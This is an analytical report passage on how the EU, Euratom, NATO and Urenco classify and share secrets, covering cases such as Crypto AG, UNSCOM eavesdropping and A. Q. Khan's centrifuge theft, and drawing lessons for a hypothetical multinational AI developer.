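The EU later built a separate secrecy system. Emilio De Capitani, a former European Parliament official who has repeatedly taken EU institutions to court over access to documents, describes its origins in *Why the European Parliament should reject (or substantially amend) the Commission’s proposal* (2025). He writes that it began in 2000, when Javier Solana, the Council's secretary-general, negotiated an interim agreement with NATO on exchanging classified information. The Netherlands and the Parliament challenged the Council's rules in court. The Council had relied on its power to organize its own work, but they believed the rules belonged in a law on public access to documents. They dropped their cases after the 2001 access law included an article on sensitive documents.

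The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 19 March 2001 adopting the Council's security regulations* (2001) gathered the Council's secrecy rules into one text. The European Commission's current rules, in *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015), also have four gradings, but the tests cover harm to the interests of the EU or its members in general, not just to their defence. Nobody may lower or remove a grading without the written consent of the originator, meaning the institution, state or outside body under whose authority the information was created or entered the EU's system.

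If these rules governed the plutonium method, the Commission would be the originator of its own laboratory's finding. France could object to the finding's release but could not impose a grading by itself. It would still control any secret it had supplied. The later system thus protects what a member contributes, while Article 24 also lets a member impose secrecy on what all the members produced together.

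The rules on staff changed less. A national authority still investigates each person, and the Commission may not authorize anyone whom that authority declines to vouch for. Unlike the 1958 regulation, the current rules let the person ask the Commission's security authority for a hearing and let the Commission ask the national authority to clarify its findings. National law governs any appeal against the investigation.

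De Capitani mainly objects that the originator's veto in the EU system applies even to the European Parliament and the Court of Justice, which are supposed to oversee the other institutions. He campaigns on this subject, but the documents support him at least on the Parliament. Under a 2014 agreement, the Council may show the Parliament classified information from other bodies or states only with the originator's prior written consent.

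In March 2022 the Commission proposed a common regulation on information security for all EU institutions and agencies. Some small bodies had no such rules, according to the proposal's explanatory memorandum on EU Monitor. The proposal would give national security authorities a committee with a purely advisory role (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119*, 2022). De Capitani urges the Parliament to reject the proposal or amend it heavily. He argues that it should rest on the treaty article about public access rather than the one about efficient administration, and that it would spread the power to classify across 64 EU bodies when the EU should be limiting that power.

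The proposal has moved slowly. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2026* (2025) listed it as pending in October 2025. The legislative tracker BILL's *Information security in the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union* listed it at first reading in the Parliament in June 2026, more than four years after the Commission presented it.

Euratom's system will stay as it is even if the proposal becomes law, because the proposal expressly excludes Euratom classified information. The Commission's 2015 rules also leave the 1958 regulation unchanged.

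## How does NATO protect secrets that belong to its members?

NATO mostly handles information that was already a member's secret before NATO received it, and its rules leave the state that supplied a secret in control of it. Euratom's Article 24, by contrast, lets one government impose secrecy on research that all the members paid for.

NATO's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security of Information*, a treaty of nine short articles signed in 1997, sets out the member states' obligations to each other. The detailed rules are in NATO's security policy, C-M(2002)49-REV1 (NATO, 2020), which replaced a 2002 text and its twelve corrections. The revision added a part on dealings with non-members but left the parts on computer systems and industrial contracts unchanged.

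### What originator control covers

Originator control is the rule that whoever created or supplied information decides its classification level, use and release. In the 1997 Agreement, this rule follows from four duties in Article 1: members must protect classified information that NATO creates or another member supplies, keep its original classification level, use it only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty, and get the originator's consent before disclosing it to anyone outside NATO.

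The originator is a state or an organization, not the person who wrote the document. The UK government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020) explains that a contractor that produces classified material is never its originator. Under the same rule, a company that trained a model under contract for a joint AI developer would have no say in the model's classification level.

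Article 1 requires the originator's consent only for disclosure outside the alliance, so the originator has less control over how its secrets are shared among members. NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, a Cold War version of the policy revised in 1974, let members' secrets circulate among the allies "without reference to the originator", as long as each reader had a need-to-know. A state that wanted tighter control had to attach conditions before sharing a document. NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* (2012), since superseded, let originators limit a document to named recipients or forbid copying without permission, though it asked them to restrict copying as rarely as possible.

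### One report's journey through NATO

In the earlier example, an air force learns how an enemy could jam a radar. If that air force is Norway's, Norway chooses the report's classification level before sending it to NATO. Under the 2012 directive, NATO Secret is for information whose disclosure would cause "grave damage to NATO", and Cosmic Top Secret is for "exceptionally grave damage". An analyst in Brussels who thinks the level is too high should tell Norway, but only Norway can lower it.

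At NATO headquarters, the report goes to a registry, an office that records who holds each classified document. Staff may copy a Secret report for colleagues who need it, but they must number the copies and record how many they made. Registries track Top Secret documents more closely and must account for every one at least once a year, down to the number of pages.

NATO's staff then combine the Norwegian report with Canadian and Italian ones in a study of radar weaknesses across the alliance. They must classify the study at least as highly as its most sensitive part. It may need a higher classification, since three reports that each describe one weakness could together show an enemy where to attack first. The staff must also carry over any restrictions that the three states placed on their reports.

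Portugal uses the same radar and receives a copy of the study. A Portuguese engineer may quote from it in a paper for colleagues who have only a national clearance, if the paper has a suitable security grading and each reader needs to see it. Portugal may not use the study to help a Portuguese company design a rival radar, because that is not a purpose of the North Atlantic Treaty.

Japan, which is not a member, now asks for the study. NATO's council has the final say over releases to outsiders, but Norway, Canada and Italy must also agree to release their own material. If Italy refuses, the staff can cut the Italian paragraphs and send the rest, unless the rest would reveal what those paragraphs said.

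Norway can also give Japan its original report without asking anyone, because Article 5 of the Agreement leaves members free to make other arrangements for secrets they originated. NATO's rule carries the opposite risk to Euratom's, because a single careless government can reveal a weakness that all the allies share.

If NATO reviews the study for declassification years later and Canada objects, the 2012 directive requires Canada to name a date or event at which it will either agree or review the question again. The directive does not limit how many times Canada may object. If nobody can identify a document's originator, a successor organization or higher authority decides, after consulting the states and NATO bodies with an interest in the subject.

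### Who clears, who inspects and who makes the rules

Each member's national security authority does most of the daily work of protecting NATO secrets. It clears the country's nationals for anything graded Confidential or above and inspects the ministries, bases and companies that hold NATO secrets on its territory. The Agreement obliges members to help with each other's vetting on request, but no member can veto another's nationals. Under the 1974 rules, if Italy learned something worrying about a Belgian employee of NATO, it was to tell Belgium. If the employee was Italian, Italy could either share what it knew with NATO, as far as its own security permitted, or withdraw the clearance and tell NATO it had done so.

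The NATO Office of Security, part of the alliance's staff, coordinates the system. It inspects NATO's headquarters and agencies and visits member states to examine how they protect NATO information. Its inspectors can report a badly run registry, but the Agreement sets no penalty for a careless state and gives no court jurisdiction over disputes. The only dependable remedy for an ally that distrusts another's safeguards is therefore to send NATO less information.

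The Security Committee, made up of representatives of the national authorities, reviews the main policy for the council's approval and approves the more detailed directives itself. The directives bind member states as well as NATO's commands and agencies, so governments must follow the committee's rules at home.

The Committee works by consensus, often through the silence procedure that Robertson used in 2002, in which a text passes unless a member objects before a deadline. The Committee and the alliance's board for communications systems approved NATO's *Primary Directive on INFOSEC* (2010), which covers computer security, in this way. The Committee also reviewed NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organisation* (2015), an amendment on industrial security, which the council then approved by the silence procedure.

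The procedure protects small states from being outvoted. It probably also favours whoever writes the draft, because a small country's security office has to find the problem in time and be willing to delay everyone else. Neither the Committee nor the Office can order Norway to release its radar report.

### Special rules for the most sensitive secrets

Under the ordinary rules, a state that gives NATO a secret has to trust every other member to vet people properly and store documents securely. States with especially valuable secrets wanted more protection, and NATO has had separate regimes for atomic information, American nuclear war plans and signals intelligence.

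NATO uses the marking ATOMAL for atomic information that the United States or Britain supplies. The marking is based on NATO's *Agreement Between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation Regarding Atomic Information* (1964), which entered into force in March 1965 after every member had notified the American government of its consent. The United States needed a separate agreement because its Atomic Energy Act allows officials to share such information abroad only under conditions set by the Act.

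An annex lists what the allies may receive. The version in Tractatenblad (2020), the Dutch government's treaty series, includes information for planning and training in the use of atomic weapons, and for civil defence against them. It also includes any other information that American authorities consider necessary to support NATO and that American law allows them to transfer. It excludes military reactors and the nuclear engines of ships. The annex was graded Secret until the council declassified it in May 2000, so the public could not read it for almost 36 years.

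The US-SIOP regime covered the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war from the early 1960s until 2003. NATO's planners needed parts of it because allied aircraft had their own nuclear targets and had to stay clear of American strikes. The Soviet Union could have learned from a leak what the United States intended to hit and when. NATO adopted special handling procedures for the plan in the 1970s.

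NATO's Military Committee, which consists of senior officers from the member states, has a separate policy for signals intelligence, which is obtained by intercepting communications. This material carries the marking Bohemia in addition to Cosmic Top Secret. Even a bland summary of an intercepted message can reveal that somebody has broken a cipher, and the target can then cut off the source by changing the cipher.

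Some of these rules may not apply to new members right away. Finland joined NATO in April 2023. The 1997 Agreement took effect for Finland that August, according to Verdragenbank's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security of Information*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Verdragenbank's *Protocol amending the Security Annex to the Agreement between the Parties*, which covers the current atomic security rules, dates Finland's acceptance to June 2024.

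### Secrets that members keep from each other

Some capabilities, such as those for cyber attacks, are so sensitive that members keep them out of NATO's system. *Five good reasons for NATO’s pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations* (2022) reports that at least 16 members had or were seeking such capabilities, and at least nine had offered to use them in support of NATO operations.

In most fields, NATO plans by finding out what capabilities each ally has, but for cyber attacks it asks only for the effect. For example, an ally might offer to shut down an enemy's air-defence network, and NATO would give permission for the attack. In principle, the other allies would not learn which software the ally used, exactly what it struck or when, and they might never find out whether the attack worked.

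The study attributes this to the nature of the tools. An advanced cyber weapon is built for a particular target using intelligence gathered in secret, so explaining the weapon can expose the source. But allies who know nothing about an attack cannot judge whether it is lawful or will disrupt their own operations. Members do routinely share information about threats for defense, and the study suggests that they could also share ordinary attack tools and withhold only the tailored ones. Its evidence is limited to public sources and conversations with practitioners, including a retired American general, because almost everything else about the subject is secret.

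This is NATO's closest parallel to the hazardous capabilities a joint AI developer would hold. If the developer's model found a flaw in a foreign army's software, a member that wanted to exploit the flaw would have the same reasons to hide it from the others.

### Is originator control worth its costs?

The argument for originator control is that states would otherwise share very little. A government that might be outvoted on the release of its best intelligence would not share it with the alliance.

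This is hard to test, since NATO has never worked without some version of originator control. The atomic agreement supports the argument, because American law would not have allowed the United States to share the information on looser terms. The cyber case shows the argument's limits, since members have originator control and still keep their attack tools to themselves. I think the rule is probably necessary for much of NATO's sharing, but it clearly isn't enough to get members to share the secrets they value most.

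One drawback is over-classification. Officials may be blamed for a leak if they grade a report too low, but they rarely suffer for grading it too high. Readers who lose time or access as a result can only ask the originator to reconsider. To counter this, the 2012 directive instructed NATO bodies to limit the number of posts that could assign gradings and to put sensitive details in appendices, so that the main text could circulate more widely. It also required them to review their own Top Secret documents at least every five years, but set no such timetable for lower gradings. There are no good public figures on how much NATO over-classifies, so this criticism rests mainly on the incentives.

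Another drawback is that no common body can release a member's secret over that member's objection, even if every other ally thinks the public should see it. This restriction also obstructs courts and parliaments. Under NATO's 2002 policy, even an unclassified paper needs the originator's approval to leave the alliance if it carries an administrative or distribution marking.

All the allies have an equal voice in writing the secrecy rules, but the rules do not entitle them to equal amounts of information. Article 5 allows separate agreements, so some allies can share more with each other than with the rest. For example, the United States, Britain and Canada share intelligence with Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes group, so two countries outside NATO may see intelligence that most NATO members do not.

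### What a departing member keeps

Under Article 9, a state leaves the 1997 Agreement by giving written notice to the American government, which keeps the treaty's official records. The departure takes effect a year later. It doesn't cancel rights already acquired or obligations already contracted, so the state must go on protecting the secrets it has received.

The Agreement does not require a departing state to return or destroy anything, nor does it end document sharing during the year of notice. In practice, the other members could stop sending sensitive material the same day, but they could not take back what the state had already learned. Old radar reports lose their value as the equipment changes, but a departing member of a joint AI developer that held a copy of the model weights could keep using them. Its former partners would have little recourse beyond a legal complaint.

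### When the organization makes the secret

NATO's rules work because most secrets already have an owner when NATO receives them. A joint AI developer would create its most important secrets itself, using money, chips and staff from all its members. The developer would be the obvious originator of the model weights, so originator control would not determine who inside the organization decides how to classify them and whether to release them. Those decisions would depend on the voting rule. If the developer's council worked by consensus, as NATO's does, one member could block any release.

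Members' secrets could still end up in the model. A government might offer classified reports on biological weapons as training data, or to help testers judge whether the model's answers were dangerous. NATO's staff can cut the Italian paragraphs from a study, but nobody can reliably remove one government's contribution from a trained model. Under NATO's rules, that government could therefore claim a veto over the release of the whole model. Founders could prevent this by keeping members' classified information out of the training data, or by making each member give up its claim before contributing any.

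## How can one member's security services come to control a shared system?

NATO's rules leave each member in charge of the secrets it supplies. But the United States, often with Britain, has done much of the work of writing the rules, approving the cipher machines, issuing the keys and staffing the offices. American security services gained influence this way because few other members were equipped for it.

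### Writing the rules

NATO codified its secrecy policy between 1953 and 1955. Alasdair Roberts, a scholar of public administration who has studied the alliance's archives, concludes that American military planners led the work, sometimes overriding civilian officials in other governments who thought the rules excessive. He also sees the influence of American domestic politics. Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists was at its height, and in January 1954 the Eisenhower administration boasted that more than 2,000 federal employees had already lost their jobs under its new loyalty rules.

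Several allies objected to the draft. Canada feared that NATO's Security Bureau would gain too much say over national policy, Denmark thought the alliance was overreaching by regulating information that had nothing to do with NATO, and Italy foresaw constitutional difficulties. The policy's scope did not change. In January 1955 Norway proposed abolishing the lowest grading, Restricted, because its vague definition might cause confusion. Most of the other allies disagreed, and Norway withdrew the proposal "for the sake of unity". In October 1957 Denmark proposed a simpler set of gradings, arguing that the existing one encouraged officials to classify too much, but this proposal also failed.

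NATO decides by consensus, which helps to explain these defeats. Norway could in principle have held up the policy in 1955, but it would have had to obstruct the whole alliance to get rid of one rubber stamp. By 1957 the policy was in force, and a state that wanted to change it needed everyone's agreement. A member that gets its preferred rules adopted early can therefore defend them later with a single vote. A joint AI developer's first security manual would be just as hard to change.

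Roberts has good evidence of who proposed what, because the minutes record it. His evidence of motives is weaker, and when he wrote, NATO had released few internal documents from after 1964. The Norwegians and Danes also lost to a majority of the allies, not just to the United States.

### Vetting as the price of nuclear information

The United States had more leverage over vetting, because it had something Britain badly wanted. Positive vetting means actively investigating a person's background, habits and associates before granting a security clearance. The Truman administration introduced a loyalty programme along these lines in 1947 and pressed Britain to follow. Many British officials found the American methods distasteful and doubted that they worked. They preferred "negative vetting", a less thorough check, backed by harsher criminal penalties for leaks. Their resistance kept positive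 vetting out of early versions of NATO's policy.

Britain gave in and adopted positive vetting in 1952. The flight of the diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, both Soviet spies, had made the British system hard to defend the year before. The American government had also made clear that Britain could not expect information on the development and deployment of nuclear weapons without positive vetting. British officials admitted that the new policy was "alien to our traditional practices" but argued that the security of the state came before individual rights. NATO's own policy came to require "unquestioned loyalty" of cleared staff, and a "reasonable doubt" about someone's loyalty was enough to remove a clearance.

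This is a clear case of one member using its supply of secrets to change how another treats its own citizens. The effect of the American pressure alone is harder to judge, since Burgess and Maclean had given Britain its own reason to tighten its checks. Britain did not get everything it wanted in return, because American law continued to bar most exchanges on weapon design until 1958, six years after Britain changed its vetting.

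### Secrecy laws for new members

States that later applied to join NATO had less bargaining power than Britain. In April 1999 the alliance told candidates that they would need sufficient safeguards for its most sensitive information. Governments in Central and Eastern Europe hurried to pass secrecy laws before the Prague summit of November 2002, where members would decide whom to admit. By then at least eleven countries in the region had such a law.

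Romania's secrecy law was among the last to pass. In April 2002 Constantin Raicu, the colonel in charge of protecting state secrets at the Romanian Intelligence Service, went to see a Senate committee. According to the newspaper *Ziua*, he told the senators that Brussels might criticize Romania if they did not pass the bill by 16 April, and that his service would accept any version if they acted quickly. They approved the text the lower house had already passed. The senators could not easily check what NATO required, because the alliance was still refusing to publish its policy.

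Roberts treats these laws as part of a long process in which NATO's rules reshaped national ones. The archivist Paul Marsden, in a review of *Blacked Out*, Roberts's 2006 book on government secrecy, calls this argument illogical because existing members with strong laws on public access were subject to the same policy, so NATO could not have asked newcomers for anything stricter. Marsden adds that the alliance released the policy in March 2005, after requests in Canada and the United States.

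Marsden shows that membership was compatible with openness, but not that the candidates knew this or felt free to act on it. A better objection to Roberts is that Hungary and Lithuania passed their secrecy laws in 1995, and Latvia in 1997, before NATO set out its demand. The demand therefore cannot explain all the candidates' secrecy laws. In Romania, NATO seems to have set the deadline, and a domestic intelligence service used it. In a joint AI developer, a national security service might likewise blame the common rules for restrictions it wanted anyway.

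### Repairing the ciphers of allies whose messages you read

In the early 1950s, the United States and Britain had good reason to strengthen their allies' weak ciphers, because the Soviet Union might be reading them. They also had a reason to leave those ciphers weak, because they could read them too. Officials struggled with this choice, according to records since released by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own.

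In July 1951 an American committee met at the Pentagon to discuss Portugal's communications. William Friedman, a codebreaker at the NSA's forerunner, chaired the meeting. NSA's *Minutes of Fifth Meeting of Ad Hoc Committee on Portuguese Communication Security* (1951) record an earlier decision to start with a document setting minimum standards for NATO countries in general.

NSA's *How to Demonstrate COMSEC Weaknesses to NATO Countries*, an undated paper from about the same period, explains the tactics (COMSEC means communications security). British and American action must not look like "a desire to dictate" to any ally, so NATO would issue the standards in its own name. Each country would measure its practices against them and assure the alliance that it complied. NATO's evaluation agency would promote the programme, advise countries that asked for help and assess the results. But Britain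 and the United States would first agree on the list of topics at a conference of their own.

In May 1953 a committee of the United States Communications Intelligence Board, which coordinated American codebreaking, reported on about six months of allied communications in *Allied (NATO) Communications Security* (1953). The committee examined 119 messages that might have broken NATO's communications rules, and also looked for leaks that could damage American interests. It found no sign of serious damage in that period, though it noted some in the past. It could do this work only because American agencies were already collecting their allies' messages.

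According to a memorandum in the same file, the United States would lose something if the allies dropped their bad procedures and insecure ciphers. The censor has blacked out what it would lose, but it was almost certainly intelligence from allied messages. The options were to call off the planned conference with Britain or to accept the loss and go ahead, and the memorandum recommended the second. The committee also favoured helping the allies to improve, and it wanted permanent arrangements for examining their traffic, partly to see whether the help was working.

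Secret records that officials wrote for each other are strong evidence that the United States monitored its allies and knew that this conflicted with protecting them. Deletions in these records make it impossible to tell how much intelligence it gave up. The allies could not have judged whether the United States was giving them the best available advice, because they did not know what intelligence it stood to lose.

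### Approving the machines

By the time NATO had common cipher equipment, an American agency was checking it. The Communications and Information Systems Security and Evaluation Agency, known as SECAN, works for NATO's Military Committee. NATO's 2010 directive on computer security lists four such agencies. The United States organizes and staffs SECAN and another agency that distributes and accounts for cipher material, and Britain runs two matching European agencies. When NATO evaluates and selects a cryptographic product, committee staff work with SECAN, and the Military Committee gives final approval.

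NATO Military Committee's *Communications Security Equipment* (1981), a two-page memorandum from October, shows the procedure. The United States asked NATO to approve the KG-84, an American-made cipher device, for information at every classification level. SECAN, in Washington, found that the device met all of NATO's security criteria, and the committee approved it. A memorandum the committee circulated two months earlier reports SECAN's favourable evaluation of two American voice scramblers, which NATO's radar aircraft used to talk to the ground.

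None of these documents names the NSA as SECAN's operator. However, the Department of Defense's *National Security Agency/Central Security Service (NSA/CSS)* (2010) makes the NSA responsible for approving the encryption on the most sensitive American government systems and for giving technical support to cryptographic arrangements with international organizations. The United States therefore probably staffs SECAN from the NSA. The same directive orders the NSA to collect foreign communications, "including through clandestine means", so the agency that probably judges NATO's ciphers also breaks other countries' ciphers.

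An agency in that position could favour its own country's products, reject a rival's, or approve a machine whose messages it knew how to read. The published documents contain no evidence that SECAN did any of these things. The United States used the KG-84 for its own secrets, which gave it a strong reason not to approve a weak design. But even a sound machine doesn't protect messages from someone who has the key, the secret setting that two offices share so that they can read each other's messages. In NATO, the two powers that evaluated the machines also handled the common keys.

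Members could challenge a choice of equipment, though with difficulty. In 1967 West Germany disputed NATO's selection of Alvis, a British cipher machine, and submitted a paper on its alleged faults. A NATO memorandum (1967) warns that it would be hard to set aside the findings of the groups that had evaluated and selected the machine. To settle this dispute between two European allies, the alliance's military headquarters in Europe suggested an unbiased investigation by experts from an agency "such as SECAN", which the Americans probably already ran.

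### Selling the machines

Crypto AG shows what a supplier can do when its customers do not know who owns it. The Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin built the company, based in Switzerland, into one of the world's leading makers of cipher machines. In 1970, according to the German broadcaster DW, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, agreed to run it together.

*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post article, describes how the CIA and its German counterpart, the BND, secretly owned the encryption company Crypto AG. It draws on a 96-page internal CIA history, a German account and interviews. Crypto sold equipment to more than 120 countries. From 1970, its owners and the NSA helped decide whom it hired, designed its technology, sabotaged its algorithms and chose which governments it sold to. At times in the 1980s, messages from Crypto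 machines made up about 40% of the foreign government communications that NSA codebreakers decoded. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company and never bought from it. BND officials were often appalled at how eagerly the Americans spied on allies. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018.

The evidence is unusually strong for a secret operation. The CIA and the BND declined to comment, but officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, then investigated with access to the country's intelligence files. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), accepts the CIA history as authentic but finds errors in what the history says about Switzerland.

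The inquiry also describes how Switzerland, the host state, became an accomplice. From late 1993 its foreign intelligence service knew that the company belonged to foreign agencies and exported weak machines. The service collected technical details so that it could read the messages too, and later secured that access with American consent. For more than two decades, no defence minister learned of the arrangement. Switzerland also benefited from it, and Swissinfo reports that a member of the delegation mentioned a hostage affair in Libya.

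Crypto AG relied on the same reputation for neutrality that had attracted CERN's founders to Geneva. Buying security equipment from a firm in a small neutral member state would not guarantee a joint AI developer's independence. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation believes that Crypto never sold weak machines to the Swiss government. It stresses that Swiss officials could examine the equipment and even influence its design, which seems to be why the government was safe. Officials had this access because the company developed its products in Switzerland, and the delegation considers it irresponsible for the government to buy encryption from foreign suppliers.

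That advice is hard to apply to a joint AI developer, because every supplier is foreign to most of its members. Crypto AG was a commercial seller, not part of a treaty organization, so the case shows that secretly weakened equipment can go undetected for decades, but it isn't evidence that anyone has planted such equipment in a shared system.

### Lending staff and tools

An organization without its own intelligence service may have to rely on those of its members, as the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to. The Security Council set up UNSCOM in 1991 to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it inspectors, and the United States flew spy planes for it. Iraq hid material and moved it ahead of inspections, so UNSCOM also began to intercept Iraqi radio messages, using equipment and analysts from a few member governments.

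In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used this eavesdropping for its own purposes. That March the Post reported that American spies had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling UNSCOM. American officials said they had been helping the inspectors to disarm Iraq. But Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had tried to steer inspections to serve their own interests, including by seeking information on Saddam Hussein's whereabouts.

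The evidence that the United States used the inspectors to spy is strong, because former insiders confirmed it on the record. The details of the hidden equipment depend more on unnamed officials. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made that accusation much harder to dismiss. By then the inspectors had left Iraq, shortly before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and UNSCOM never returned. The spying was only one reason, since Iraq had obstructed inspections from the start and the Security Council was divided over sanctions. But when the council created a successor in December 1999, it specified that the inspectors would be international civil servants, who, like CERN's staff, may not take instructions from governments.

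NATO is a milder case. In a leaked staff newsletter, NSA (2005) describes the work of its four liaison officers at the alliance's headquarters in Brussels. One was embedded in NATO's own staff to get as much NSA reporting as possible to the allies. The other three worked in the American delegation, where one looked for intelligence that would give American negotiators "key insights on issues under discussion at NATO" and two advised on cryptographic policy, testing and products. According to the newsletter, all four were there to support American policy and interests.

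The newsletter shows one agency supplying secrets to the alliance, advising on its ciphers and helping one delegation negotiate with the rest. A smaller ally would have had trouble doing all three. None of this is scandalous, since every ally sends people to Brussels to promote its interests, and the newsletter does not say whether the negotiators' intelligence came from spying on other members.

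### Distrust among allies

Members that share a secrecy system may still distrust each other. In NATO's early years, Britain and the United States especially distrusted France, where the Communist Party was one of the largest parties and had held ministries until 1947. In March 1948, American, British and Canadian officials met at the Pentagon for secret talks on what became the North Atlantic Treaty. They left France out, partly because they feared leaks. Donald Maclean, one of the British diplomats at the talks, was already spying for the Soviet Union.

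The USCIB file contains a draft American paper on how to tell one government that its diplomatic ciphers were insecure. The censor has removed the country's name, but it was almost certainly France, because the country belonged to a three-power security group with the United States and Britain and the meeting was to take place in Paris. The Americans had agreed to approach its foreign ministry only once the country's general security had improved, and were now considering a method Britain had proposed in December 1951. This caution was reasonable, because warning a government that its ciphers are weak reveals that somebody can read them. But it left an ally using weak ciphers for at least a year and a half while its partners decided whether to trust it with the warning.

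Both episodes suggest that a powerful service's judgement of its allies is a poor basis for deciding who gets access. The country excluded from the Pentagon talks was the wrong one, or at least not the only risky one.

The allies have continued to doubt one another since the Cold War ended. Ballast's *Trust (in) NATO* treats political distrust as one of several obstacles to sharing intelligence across the whole alliance, along with differences of language, capability and national interest. NATO appointed its first assistant secretary general for intelligence and security only in October 2016.

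### What the weaker members gained, and how they resisted

The allies had good reasons to accept this dependence. Few of them could have designed strong cipher machines alone in 1950, and without American or British help they were often exposed to Soviet eavesdropping. In 1949 the Americans accepted a British proposal to supply the British Typex Mark II cipher machine to the Western Union, the defence pact that preceded NATO. The 1953 memorandum credits NATO's own cipher systems with keeping military communications in a better state than those of the allies' civil ministries. The NSA's embedded officer helped to supply NATO commands in Afghanistan and Kosovo with American intelligence that most members could not have gathered for themselves.

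Members also pushed back, with mixed results. Britain held out against positive vetting for about five years. West Germany contested the choice of Alvis, and the BND eventually left Crypto AG, though mainly because it feared exposure. France went furthest, leaving NATO's integrated military command in 1966. It stayed in the alliance and in 1981 still received the Military Committee's notices about approved cipher equipment. A state can therefore withdraw from part of a shared system without losing all the system's benefits, at least if it is large enough to arm itself and gather its own intelligence. Norway and Denmark had no comparable alternative, which may be why they gave way over a single grading.

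The cases suggest that dependence on a stronger service becomes control by it when the weaker members can neither check its work nor do without it. Dependence alone did not always lead to control. The table lists the functions through which services exerted influence. A joint AI developer would need someone to perform each of these functions, and it would also have to deal with the separate power of the state that hosts its data centres.

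| Function | Who used it | Counterpart in a joint AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | American planners, in NATO's policy of 1953–55 | Writing the security manual and the tests for hazardous capabilities |
| Vetting | The United States, through its demands on Britain | Deciding which engineers may work on which models |
| Supplying or certifying equipment | The CIA and BND through Crypto AG; the United States held a similar position in SECAN, with no proof of abuse | Providing or approving chips, encryption and monitoring software |
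| Seconding staff | American intelligence, in UNSCOM | Lending security officers and testers |
| Supplying secrets | The United States, with nuclear information | Providing warnings about spies and classified data for testing models |

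## How have other treaty bodies guarded dangerous technology?

The secrets that NATO's members share are mostly reports. A joint AI developer would have to keep thieves from copying a working product that its owners want to use. Urenco, a company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up to enrich uranium, has had that problem since the 1970s. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have a related problem, because their inspectors examine factories and laboratories whose owners distrust each other, and must keep most of what they see confidential.

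### How three governments shared the centrifuge

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need 2–5%. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning uranium gas at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions per minute, so the heavier molecules drift outwards, as the European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.3099* (2004) explains. Each machine raises it only slightly, so a plant passes the gas through many in turn, and with enough passes the same machines can make uranium for bombs.

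The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, agreeing to combine their centrifuge work. The English text is in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Urenco is a company, not a treaty organization, but the governments supervise it through a Joint Committee whose directives it must carry out. Each government has one representative and one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. The committee settles questions about classification and security, approves the sites of major plants, and decides whether centrifuge information or equipment may leave the three countries.

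Originator control applies to secrets that a government brings into the project. If Britain contributes a design graded Secret, the other two may not lower the grading without Britain's consent. The Joint Committee directs how to apply the gradings to anything the partners develop together. One member of the committee can only block a change, whether the others want more secrecy or less, whereas under Euratom's Article 24 one member can force a higher grading.

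Each government names a national agency to apply the rules on its own territory, with safeguards that meet an agreed minimum. The committee may demand reports from these agencies, but the treaty gives it no inspectors. If a jointly developed secret leaks, the committee must be told "without delay". The country where the leak happened is then solely responsible for the investigation and any prosecution, though the others may submit evidence. A government can take a dispute to arbitration only if no other party objects on security grounds, so a state accused of lax security could block arbitration.

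### What A. Q. Khan took, and who failed to stop him

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). He stayed at FDO for about three years and spent a short period at Almelo translating papers that, by most accounts, described German centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 and built up its enrichment programme.

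Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the House of Commons in December 1979 how the Dutch had broken the rules (Hansard (1979)). Citizens of a fourth country could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express agreement, and nobody had asked for it in Khan's case. Nobody told the committee when he left for Pakistan, and it learned of the apparent breach only long afterwards. Britain had asked the Dutch to explain but received "no satisfactory explanation".

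The rules would probably have kept Khan out if the Dutch had followed them. The Joint Committee largely agreed, concluding in September 1979 that its procedures were adequate in principle. It arranged for the three security authorities to report regularly on how they were applying them. The finding was convenient for the committee, which was responsible for the rules, but it was also an admission that for seven years the committee had had no reliable way of knowing whether a member was ignoring them.

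The delay also did damage. Tam Dalyell, the member of Parliament who had forced the debate, pointed out that Pakistan had been buying high-frequency inverters, which can power centrifuges, from a factory in England. If officials had known about Khan, they might have understood the purchases sooner. Britain did not control exports of these inverters until late 1978.

In February 1980 the Dutch government published an edited version of its own investigation into the Khan affair. This version said that investigators could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them to a foreign power. In 2005 a Dutch radio programme obtained the secret version of July 1979. Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), an archive on the Dutch nuclear industry, holds the programme's press text, which quotes the investigators' conclusion that Khan had been able to gather all of FDO's knowledge of centrifuges,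 probably including the 4M, then a very advanced design. Kernenergie in Nederland notes elsewhere that the published version left out the 4M.

Dutch prosecutors announced a criminal inquiry only in 1981. According to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, a court later sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for two letters asking a former colleague for details of centrifuge parts, but an appeals court cleared him on a technicality. In 2004 he admitted selling enrichment technology to other countries (Breivik and Toft, 2007, *The A.Q. Khan network*). His customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea.

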